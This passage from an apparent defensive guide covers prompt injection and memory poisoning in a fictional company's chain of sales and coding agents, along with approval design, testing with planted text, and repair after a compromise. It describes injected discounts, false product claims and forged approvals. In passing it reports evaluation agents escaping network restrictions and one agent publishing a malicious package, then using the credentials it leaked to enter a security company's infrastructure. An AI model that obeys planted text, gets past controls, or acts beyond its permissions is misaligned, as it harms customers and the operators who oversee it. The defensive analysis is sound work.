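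| Poisoned memory | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval in a document | On, plus a filter | 0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

When memory was poisoned, the checks stopped every unsafe task even though the attacker bypassed every review. The test set the bypass rate at 100%, so that rate doesn't measure how often a reviewer fails.

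The researchers then tested the two checks separately against an attacker who had the signing key. Tokens alone gave no protection, since the attacker could sign any approval. A valid signature shows only that the key's holder approved an action, not that the company's rules allow it. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe task. Tokens could still stop an attacker without the key from forging or reusing an approval, but the researchers didn't test this.

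The policy check's perfect score calls for some caution because the main version took its rules from the labels the researchers used to grade the results, so it could hardly get an answer wrong. They repeated the attacks with a handwritten list of permitted actions that didn't use the labels, and again no unsafe action ran. But the same group wrote the list and the tasks, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. Tarnfield's managers would have to write rules that cover requests they hadn't thought of.

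The forged documents led the validator to refuse every unsafe task, but also about half of the safe ones. The token and policy checks can only block actions that the validator has approved, so they can't have reduced the refusals of safe tasks from 59.3% to 49.1%. That rate fell because the validator's decisions varied from run to run.

Refusals fell when a filter, another call to the same model, removed claims of prior approval from the researcher agent's summary. The validator then blocked only 7.4% of safe tasks, but it approved 4.2% of unsafe ones, or about three of 72. The policy check stopped those too. These few cases are useful evidence because the check caught a model's own mistakes rather than a forgery the researchers had scripted.

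Every model-based agent used Gemma 4 31B, and the forged approvals were obvious. Subtler forgeries might get past both the filter and the validator more often, but they wouldn't affect the policy check, which doesn't read the text.

### A policy for the outreach agent

Tarnfield can start with three rules for outreach:

| Rule | Where the code gets the facts | What the code ignores |
|---|---|---|
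| The discount is at most 15% | Tarnfield's price list and the final price in the quote | The discount the agent says it is giving |
| At most 200 recipients a day, unless a person has approved the campaign | The email system's log and a separate approval system | A CRM note or message saying that someone approved it |
| Every address belongs to a contact who has consented | A consent list that no agent can edit | The address in the lead record |

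The consent list needs the most care because addresses in the CRM can come from the public form. Tarnfield can send each new contact a confirmation link and have ordinary code add the address to the list when someone clicks it. *Agenra* (2026) warns that a compromised directory can return the wrong address even when the check follows its rule correctly.

Each permission should also be specific. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) ties each one to a particular object, operation, destination, actor and policy version. For example, permission for the outreach agent to send Larkhill its quote wouldn't let that agent send the quote to another hotel, or let the reporting agent send it at all.

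The poisoned request for a 40% discount for 4,000 people fails the first rule. On a $10,000 subscription, the quote would show a price of $6,000, so the code calculates a 40% discount and rejects the request. The request also fails the second rule because it has 4,000 recipients and no approved campaign, and it fails the third if any address is missing from the consent list. If the planted text claims that the sales director has agreed, the claim has no effect because the code doesn't read it.

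The attacker could instead stay within the rules. At 200 recipients a day, emailing 4,000 people would take 20 days, which gives Tarnfield time to notice. The limit causes this delay only if the code adds up recipients across all of the day's requests. If it applied the limit to each request separately, twenty requests could reach everyone in minutes. *Agenra* counts every permitted attempt against the limit, even if the tool then fails. Otherwise, an attacker who could make successful emails look like failures could keep sending.

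Discounts can add up too. If outreach takes 15% off a price that is already 15% lower, the customer gets 27.75% off, and a third round brings it to 38.6%. So the code should always compare the final price with the list price. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) examines the general problem that actions can pass separate checks and still be unacceptable together. Code can add up emails and discounts, but it can't work out the purpose behind a series of permitted actions.

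The policy also can't catch a false claim in a permitted email. Suppose planted text says that Tarnfield will launch its payroll export in December, when it has no such plan. Outreach repeats this in emails to 150 consented contacts and offers each a 10% discount. The emails pass all three rules even though they promise 150 hotels a feature that doesn't exist.

Tarnfield could add a rule that outreach may describe the product only in sentences from an approved list. That would stop this claim, but it would make the emails less personal, and the check would still miss any false claim that no rule covers, such as one about a competitor. An integrity label would mark the email as based on untrusted text, but the same is true of nearly every email that outreach writes.

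### Trust scores and agents that behave well until it matters

Unlike fixed rules, a trust score changes as an agent builds up a record, so it could help the company notice if the agent starts to behave differently.

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces A-Trust, which scores messages between agents. It uses a language model's attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each part of its input, to estimate whether a message has problems with factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity or language quality. The system discards the message if any score crosses a threshold.

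In the main tests, A-Trust caught 77–90% of malicious messages and flagged about 7–10% of messages in runs without an attack. In one test, an attack meant to make a group of agents refuse their tasks succeeded 94.6% of the time without A-Trust and 23.5% with it. But none of A-Trust's six standards covers authority, so an unauthorized request for a 40% discount could pass all of them if it were clear, relevant and well written.

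He and colleagues also used the scores to remove any agent if A-Trust flagged more than 80% of its messages over its last 20 queries. This removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, but the malicious agents in the test misbehaved persistently. If an agent sends one message per query and has a clean record, the system won't remove it until A-Trust has flagged 17 messages. An agent that misbehaves half the time might never reach the threshold.

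He et al. discuss attackers who behave well at first but didn't test any. They argue that the message filter would still catch the harmful messages. At the detection rates they measured, it would catch most of them, but an attacker who needs only one message to get through would have roughly a 10–23% chance of succeeding.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* is designed for this kind of attacker. It keeps five scores for each agent, covering factual reliability, behaviour, role, social accountability and institutional rules. Each score is

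T = a / (a + b)

where a is the weight of past successes and b the weight of past failures. At every check, the system first multiplies both by γ, a number slightly below 1, so that old evidence fades. It then adds 1 to a for a success, or ω to b for a failure, with ω above 1 so that failures count for more. A low score in a basic layer, such as factual reliability, also pulls down the layers that depend on it. An agent keeps a permission only while its combined score and the relevant separate scores stay above their thresholds.

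In a simulation, an agent passed about 90% of its checks for 80 steps. Its factual reliability then fell to 30%, but it stayed just as agreeable. The system withdrew the agent's permission an average of 3.1 steps later, whereas a system that judged only behaviour would have let the agent continue. The simulation used no language model, and it assumed that a check on each layer would give a useful signal.

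Even 3.1 steps is too slow if the first harmful step is an email to 4,000 people. One failure also has little effect on a good record. With the simulation's settings (γ = 0.985 and ω = 3), an agent that has passed 99% of its checks over a long period has a score of about 0.97 in that layer, and one failure lowers it only to about 0.93. The 15% limit on discounts applies regardless of the agent's record, so it works just as well on the first harmful email.

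A good record is also weak evidence that an agent that reads outside text can be trusted. Tarnfield's outreach agent could handle a thousand ordinary leads correctly and still obey the first planted instruction it sees. Its behaviour would change suddenly, so its score wouldn't drop beforehand.

Scores are still useful for problems that fixed rules miss, such as an enrichment agent whose company data becomes less accurate over several weeks. Tarnfield can use a falling score to restrict an agent or start an investigation. It shouldn't use a high score to raise the discount limit, because that would give an attacker a reason to wait until the score is high before acting.

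### Which actions need a person

A person can judge things that code can't, such as whether a promise to a customer makes sense. But a person's attention is limited, so Tarnfield should reserve it for actions that are rare, hard to undo and difficult to cover with a rule:

| Action | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email to one consented contact within the limits | Ordinary code | There are too many for careful review |
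| Campaign to more than 200 people | The sales director, once per campaign | It is rare, and nobody can recall the emails |
| Discount above 15% | Code refuses, and a salesperson may send the quote personally | The agent has no need for this authority |
| Change to the product's code | An engineer, before release | It affects every customer |
| New deal value in the CRM | Ordinary code checks the range | Tarnfield can correct it later |

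A person can approve a whole plan instead of approving each action separately. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this and several other arrangements, including approving related actions in batches and prompting the person only when an agent tries to leave its sandbox. Some tools also let the person edit an action before approving it, so if the sales director likes a campaign but not its discount, she can lower the discount instead of rejecting the whole campaign.

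For discounts, refusing the action is safer than asking a person to approve it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things.

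People in the group with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. Overall, the group with rules blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, and the other group blocked about 60%.

The groups weren't perfectly comparable, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. Many of the unrequested actions also seemed helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Still, requiring an agent to ask for approval protects the company only if the person sometimes refuses.

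### What the approver has to see

A request can look harmless when the problem arose several steps earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

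They showed such requests to 80 volunteers, divided among four versions of the approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions:

| What the person saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
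| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The last version added one sentence that connected the earlier steps to the pending action, with links to the evidence. People did better with it than with the log, but with 20 people per version, the difference could be due to chance. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either version. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of all unsafe actions. These volunteers also saw far more attacks than an ordinary employee would.

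For a campaign, Tarnfield's approval screen should show the sales director's original instruction, the exact email, the discount, the number of recipients and how many of them have consented. It should also give the consequence in one sentence, such as "This would offer 40% off to 4,000 people, based on a request from an unknown sender." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether the action can be undone. Ordinary code should supply all these facts.

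Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind the screen as an automatic gate. For one agent, attack runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 of 120 to 6, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. The gate also blocked actions for which the software returned "unknown" because its records were incomplete. When the researchers removed some of the records, legitimate completion dropped to 76.7%. They suggest sending the unknown cases to a person with a note of what is missing.

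### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

Anthropic also tested whether people would stop dangerous commands. According to Hyrax's summary of the results, they stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The classifier also missed about one dangerous command in nine, so it cannot replace a fixed rule.

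If Tarnfield's sales director had to approve each of outreach's 200 daily emails, at 33 seconds per email, she would spend nearly two hours a day on it. Approving a campaign once takes far less time and may get more of her attention. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, though they may reject many of them because they want a different plan, not because they see a danger.

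Fatigue can also build up over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in public projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on the code fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval rates for code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

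Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so the rise in approvals may have been a reasonable response to better code from the agents. They recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else check after a long run of approvals. Tarnfield could do both for its coding agent's changes with little extra work.

People also tire of prompts and switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. In 80 of them, the user let the agent act without asking, as in the Jira demonstration. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

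### Making an approval cover only what the person approved

Even after careful review, an approval can fail if the agent changes the action afterwards. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) found 17 security advisories in three products for flaws that allowed similar failures, all since fixed. In 12, the agent could do something the approval didn't cover. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

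A signed approval can prevent this. Verifiable Intent, a standard Mastercard and Google released in early 2026, cryptographically ties an agent's purchases to a person's authorisation. Tarnfield could do something similar for campaigns. When the sales director approves one, the approval system would sign a record of the exact email, the discount, the recipient list and an expiry date. If an agent then added an address or changed a word, the signature would no longer match.

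The code has to check the approval immediately before sending, because the director may withdraw it after the outreach agent has read it. If a campaign to 4,000 people goes out in batches of 500, the code should check before each batch. Then, if she withdraws the approval after the second batch, the remaining 3,000 people won't receive the email.

No agent should be able to use the signing key or press the approve button through the director's account. Someone may still steal the key, and in the test by Safin and colleagues, an attacker with the key could approve anything. Tarnfield should therefore apply the discount and consent rules even to a signed campaign. A thief could then email every contact who has consented, but could not offer more than 15% off.

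## Testing a chain and repairing it after a compromise

Tarnfield's limits, labels and approvals protect it only if every route to a harmful action passes through them. Tarnfield can send harmless text through its own chain to look for routes that bypass these controls. It also needs a repair plan for attacks its tests miss.

### A test with marked text

The test runs on a copy of the chain with invented customers and separate accounts. The copy's tools record each email or code change instead of sending or making it. Each planted text contains a unique marker and a harmless request or false claim with a visible effect, such as an invented feature being ranked first. The test needs the visible effect as well as the marker because an agent may drop the marker from a summary and still pass on the claim.

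1. Choose where to plant the text. *MetaPI* (2026) starts from the actions that change something, traces each one back to the data the agent read first, and works out who controls every value. The reach calculation runs the other way, from entry points to actions, so each method can catch an arrow the other missed.
2. Run the chain with nothing planted. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) uses such a control to measure how often the scoring reports an attack that never took place.
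3. Plant the text at each entry point and let the whole chain run, including later tasks that may retrieve stored text.
4. Plant the same text at each handoff, as if the upstream agent had written it.
5. Send ordinary leads and tickets through the same defences.
6. Repeat everything after a change to a model, prompt, tool or connection.

Tarnfield should record four results separately:

| Result | How to check it | What Tarnfield could miss without it |
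|---|---|---|
| Did the text survive? | Look for the code and the claim in each agent's output | Poisoned text that no agent has used yet |
| Did it change a decision? | Compare the agent's choice with the control run | A steered agent whose action a later check blocked |
| Did an action follow? | Read the records of the email and code tools | The harm itself |
| How much legitimate work stopped? | Count refused leads and tickets | A defence that works by refusing nearly everything |

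Results at different stages of an attack can differ widely. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed planted content through 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases but led to the harmful result in 50.3%. Safin and colleagues also measured bypassed reviews separately from unsafe actions, because a later check can hide a reviewer's failures.

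Suppose Tarnfield tests an attack on its coding agent and gets these invented results:

| Where the text enters | Reached coding | Changed coding's plan | Changed the test code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (control) | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Lead form | 6 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Ticket, just before coding | 60 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 9 of 60 |

Tarnfield can't conclude that the lead form is safe from the last column alone, which shows no successful attacks through it. That result depends on earlier agents happening to lose the text, which still reached the coding step 10% of the time. Text that was already in a ticket changed the code 15% of the time. If the surviving text from the form works equally well, about 1.5% of attacks through the form would succeed, and 60 trials would show no success about 40% of the time.

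### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

Suppose an attacker plants a support ticket asking for a change that would expose hotel staff's personal data. When each agent is tested alone, the feedback-analysis and ticket-filing agents pass because they relay the request accurately, and the coding agent passes because it refuses the request in the customer's original wording. In the working chain, the coding agent instead receives a neatly written ticket from the ticket-filing agent and makes the change.

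For this reason, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that analyzing components separately is insufficient. The agencies say much of the risk comes from interactions between parts that may each look sound. They also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so Tarnfield's invented customers should look like real ones.

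Attacks have also grown longer. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) arranges known incidents by date and finds that they progressed from two-stage exploits to five-stage campaigns. Zenity's AgentFlayer is among the longest. A test that stops after the first agent covers only the beginning of such an attack.

### The AI-Q Research Assistant

In late 2025, NVIDIA and the security company Lakera tested individual stages of a working pipeline as well as the whole. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes their attacks on NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary with more searches, and formats a final report.

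The researchers inserted attacks either in the user's request or directly in the search results. If a tester plants a poisoned document and nothing happens, the model may have resisted it, or the search may never have returned it. Inserting the attack directly in the results rules out the second explanation, but the scores then apply to text that has already reached the model. A real attacker would first have to get the search to return the document.

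The test covered 22 scenarios, with 21 attacks per scenario and five runs per attack, for a total of 2,310 runs. The researchers measured the effect at three writing stages. They also published 10,796 traces (full records of individual runs) from this test and related experiments.

Scores ran from 0 to 1. In one scenario, a report that included the attacker's link scored 0.5, and one that also filled in the user's details scored 1. The averages were:

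| Where the attack entered | After the first summary | In the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| User's request | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Attacks in search results weakened at both later stages. The paper reports reductions of 68% and 65%, but its scores fit only if those percentages are the shares that remained (0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 ≈ 0.17). The attacks probably weakened because later stages kept rewriting the text to answer a harmless question, so unrelated material dropped out. When the question itself was the harmful request, the same rewriting did not remove it.

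This distinction matters at Tarnfield because a stranger's text can change from one kind of attack to the other. The text starts as material to summarize in a lead record, then becomes the coding agent's task once the requirements agent has turned it into a specification. The AI-Q results give no reason to expect the attack to weaken after that.

Although the average score was 0.17, at least one attack succeeded completely in 19 of the 22 scenarios. The exceptions were text designed to copy itself from stage to stage, an attempt to extract the system's own instructions, and one of two attempts to plant false facts. When the researchers told the final stage to leave out unrelated links and strings, the scores for that group of attacks fell by about half, but at least one attack still worked in every scenario in the group. They didn't measure whether the new instruction made the reports less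 useful.

A language model graded many of the results. In a sample of 99, it agreed exactly with human graders 76.8% of the time and gave slightly lower scores on average (0.27 against 0.30). The fall from 0.38 to 0.17 is too large for such errors to explain, but the rise from 0.42 to 0.44 may not be a real change. The assistant also follows a fixed sequence of steps and has read-only tools, so the study shows how poisoned text affects a report but not how often it leads to a harmful action.

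### How much a clean test proves

If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the p for which that chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent trials with no unsafe action | Highest rate the test still allows |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
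| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an attack fails in all 60 trials, its true success rate could still be about 5%. If it fails in all 300, the rate could still be 1%, and an attacker who sent 100 independent forms at that rate would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Repeats of the same prompt aren't independent, since a model that resists a text once will probably resist it again. When each attack runs m times, a rough estimate of how many independent trials the total is worth is

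n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how similar the repeats are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Each AI-Q scenario had 105 runs, made of 21 attacks repeated five times. Here is what a clean result would have shown in such a scenario:

| Similarity of repeats (ρ) | Independent trials the 105 runs are worth | Highest rate a clean result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 35 | 8.2% |
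| 1 | 21 | 13.3% |

A clean test can't be used to estimate ρ, because every run has the same outcome. It's safer to count different attacks than runs, though even that count can overstate how much was tested, since testers often make many attacks by varying a few originals. Repeated runs are still useful for finding attacks that work only occasionally.

The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test, but an attacker who adapts will look for one that doesn't. If some unlisted text works 30% of the time, 300 clean trials with other texts provide no information about it. Ghosh and colleagues regard success against a fixed attack list as an upper bound on a system's security, not proof of it, and they warn that testing with attacks that don't suit the application makes the system look more secure than it is.

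A fixed list is good for detecting whether an update has made the chain worse. To simulate an adaptive attacker, Tarnfield could give a tester a week, let her read the agents' refusals and revise her text, and record how long she takes to cause an unsafe action. The result would depend on her skill, but the test would be closer to the attacks Tarnfield faces than a fixed list is.

### Signs of a compromised agent

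Testing can't cover every attack, so Tarnfield also has to watch the chain while it runs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comparing agents with their usual behaviour and flagging differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does. Four signs are particularly useful for linked agents:

| Sign | Example at Tarnfield | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
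| A tool unrelated to the task | Scoring searches customers' contracts | A developer has extended its job |
| A new partner | Lead intake calls coding | An administrator has put both in one team |
| An approval quoted inside data | A lead's comments claim that the sales director agreed to a discount | A salesperson pasted in an email thread |
| A sudden shift in scores | Top-priority leads rise from 10% to 28% | A trade fair brought in large hotels |

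Ordinary code can detect the first two signs by checking activity against a list of the tools each agent normally uses and the partners it normally calls. The quoted approval is harder to catch because its wording varies. No single sign proves a compromise, but two together, such as a new partner and a sudden shift in scores, would justify pausing the handoffs involved.

A compromised agent may show none of these signs. The agencies point out that it can appear to work normally while using its legitimate access, so its actions look legitimate in the audit log. They recommend preventing agents from writing to logs and requiring a person to approve any log deletion.

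### Preparing the repair

Official guidance covers parts of the repair. The six agencies advise organisations to develop and test ways to detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, divides the work into containment, eradication and recovery. It recommends disabling an agent's tools, resetting memory, quarantining data sources, replacing keys and removing poisoned data. The steps below apply this advice to Tarnfield's chain. The steps for handling outputs that several agents have reused are inferred from research and are not an established procedure.

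Suppose 40 of last week's 200 leads contain planted text. The attacker used the names of real hotels and their managers' real addresses. The text caused scoring to give all 40 top priority and outreach to promise features that Tarnfield doesn't have. It also made two invented features look popular in the weekly summary, which still reached feedback analysis as written text. A week later, a sales manager notices that 56 of the 200 leads have top priority, when 20 would be normal.

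### Stopping the spread

Tarnfield first stops the handoffs, including CRM triggers, scheduled jobs, the copying of support tickets into the engineering tracker, and the queue of outgoing emails. Disconnecting only the lead form would leave every downstream agent working from what it has already received.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment. Tarnfield can pause handoffs first, because a pause deletes nothing, but it should copy the leads, prompts, memories, logs and raw outputs before it resets anything. The raw outputs matter because a model may later give a different answer to the same prompt. The coalition also warns that attackers can target AI tools used for the investigation. A model that summarises the 40 leads for an investigator will also read the planted text, so it should run in a sandbox without access to real tools.

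Next, Tarnfield revokes the credentials of every agent that received the text, directly or through other agents, along with any passwords or keys in records those agents could read. The planted text may not have exposed any of them, but checking would take longer than replacing them. SC Media reports that replacing credentials was also part of the containment when OpenAI's evaluation agents escaped their network restrictions in July 2026.

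### Finding the first record and everything derived from it

An investigator can start with a false promise in an email and work back through the score and the company profile to the lead. *AgentTracer* (2026) automates this search by reconstructing which earlier tool calls influenced a harmful one. In an exploratory test on 45 attacks that crossed sessions, it identified where the attack text had entered in more than 85% of cases. It works less well when an agent's reasoning isn't in the log.

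The first poisoned lead Tarnfield finds may not be the earliest. An attacker could have submitted a single test form a month ago, and last week's backup would then already contain planted text. Tarnfield should search older leads for similar wording, senders and submission patterns before choosing a backup to trust.

Following its provenance records forwards from the 40 leads, Tarnfield finds 158 more items to repair:

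| Derived item | Number | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Company profiles | 40 | Withdraw |
| Scores | 40 | Withdraw |
| Outreach emails | 40 | Cancel the 14 still waiting, correct the 26 already sent |
| Notes in outreach's memory | 26 | Delete |
| Weekly summary | 1 | Rebuild from the other 160 leads |
| Ranking of requests | 1 | Rebuild from the new summary |
| Specifications | 3 | Withdraw two, recheck one |
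| Engineering tickets | 5 | Close three, recheck two |
| Code changes | 2 | Reverse both, including one already in use |

Tarnfield should recheck the specification for the payroll export, which genuine hotels also requested. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) makes the same allowance for outputs that a trusted source independently supports. But Tarnfield shouldn't approve the old specification unchanged, because the planted text may have altered its details.

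### Clearing memories and recomputing

Asking an agent to clean its own memory is unreliable. Chen and colleagues gave poisoned agents the same neutral request to repair their memories. The agents removed or neutralised the planted content and kept every good memory the case required in only 56.1% of cases. The researchers judged this by inspecting the stored data rather than trusting an agent's claim that it had deleted something. Tarnfield should do the same.

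Deleting entries by their source works better than searching for suspicious text. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for agent memory, compares seven ways of repairing a memory store with 30 planted entries. Methods score higher for removing bad entries, keeping useful ones and preventing the bad ones from returning. Doing nothing and deleting everything both scored 0. Deleting all entries from untrusted sources scored best, at 0.64, while content detectors scored 0.036 because the planted entries looked like plausible facts. The paper tests a feature of its own format, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

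Source-based deletion removed four of the five kinds of planted entry, but not the kind mixed with genuine information. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) identifies the same difficulty and proposes letting poisoned memories fade instead of continually checking for them. After a known attack, though, Tarnfield needs to confirm that the entries are gone. If outreach keeps a separate memory for each prospect, Tarnfield can delete all the memories linked to the poisoned leads without losing anything about its other prospects.

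Tarnfield then recomputes the affected outputs in the order the chain produced them, starting with the summary. The email and code tools must stay off during the rerun, or it could resend emails to real prospects.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* compares two approaches to repair in 150 controlled cases. Following recorded dependencies and rerunning only the affected work restored a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair. The dependency-based approach also needed 41.8% fewer model calls, but the fault recurred more often (26.6% compared with 12.1%). Tarnfield has only one summary, one ranking and a few specifications to rebuild, so redoing all of them takes little effort and is safer.

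### Correcting what has left the chain

A person should write to the 26 hotels, since outreach is still under repair and another automated email might repeat the error. The message should withdraw the false promises, explain that the hotel may never have contacted Tarnfield, and name someone to call. Tarnfield should close the three bad tickets with a note explaining why, because an agent could otherwise treat them as precedents. It should also look for copies in other systems, such as the support tool or an outside email product. A lawyer should check whether the incident triggers any reporting duties, which vary by country and industry.

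Before restarting, Tarnfield runs the 40 planted texts through its test copy to see whether the attack still works. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to reproduce the attack, restoring service in phases, and monitoring more closely during recovery. Tarnfield could restart lead intake and enrichment first, and restart coding only after an engineer has checked the new specifications. The coalition also recommends quarterly exercises, in which Tarnfield could use 40 dummy leads to practise the whole repair and find out which records are missing before it needs them.

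### Repair when nobody kept provenance

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, explains that recovery depends on a record connecting evidence, memory, actions and changes. Without such a record, Tarnfield could still find 146 of the 158 items, because the CRM links profiles, scores and emails to each lead, and outreach's notes name the prospect. The other 12 items, which include the changes to the product, come from the weekly summary and the steps after it, and are the hardest to trace.

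As a cautious substitute, Tarnfield can use timestamps and treat everything the product agents wrote after the summary as suspect. If they produced 9 specifications, 31 tickets and 14 code changes that week, engineers have to review all 54 items, although the planted text affected only 10.

Tarnfield can reduce the work by generating the summary several times from all 200 leads and several times from the 160 clean ones. A feature request that appears only when the 40 poisoned leads are included probably came from them. Repetition is necessary because a model's summaries vary even when the leads are the same. This comparison should work, but that is an inference. It can miss a small influence, and it requires knowing which leads are poisoned.

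If Tarnfield can't identify them, it can restore an older copy of the system. The *Agentic AI addendum introduction* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls for ways to stop agents quickly and return to the last known safe state. Restoring the older copy would also lose genuine leads and customer replies received since that copy was made. Tarnfield can recover the leads if it has kept the original form submissions, but it has to screen those submissions before any agent reads them again.

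### What Tarnfield cannot undo

Tarnfield can send corrections for the 26 emails, but hotel managers may have already acted on the originals. If one has cancelled another supplier because of the promised feature, Tarnfield may have to negotiate compensation. Reversing the deployed code change stops further harm but doesn't recover data that has already leaked. Tarnfield can replace leaked passwords, but it can't make a leaked customer list private again.

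Quick removal may also come too late to prevent harm. SC Media describes a malicious software package that an Anthropic agent published during an evaluation. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them, a security scanner, exposed credentials that the agent then used to enter a security company's infrastructure.

An agent can take an irreversible action even when no attacker is involved. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a press report about an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes for its user. The assistant couldn't restore the customer's place.

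A delay can help if it lasts longer than detection usually takes. Tarnfield needed a week to notice the poisoned leads, so holding each email for an hour would have stopped very few of them. Holding the coding agent's changes for a release every two weeks could have kept both changes from reaching customers.
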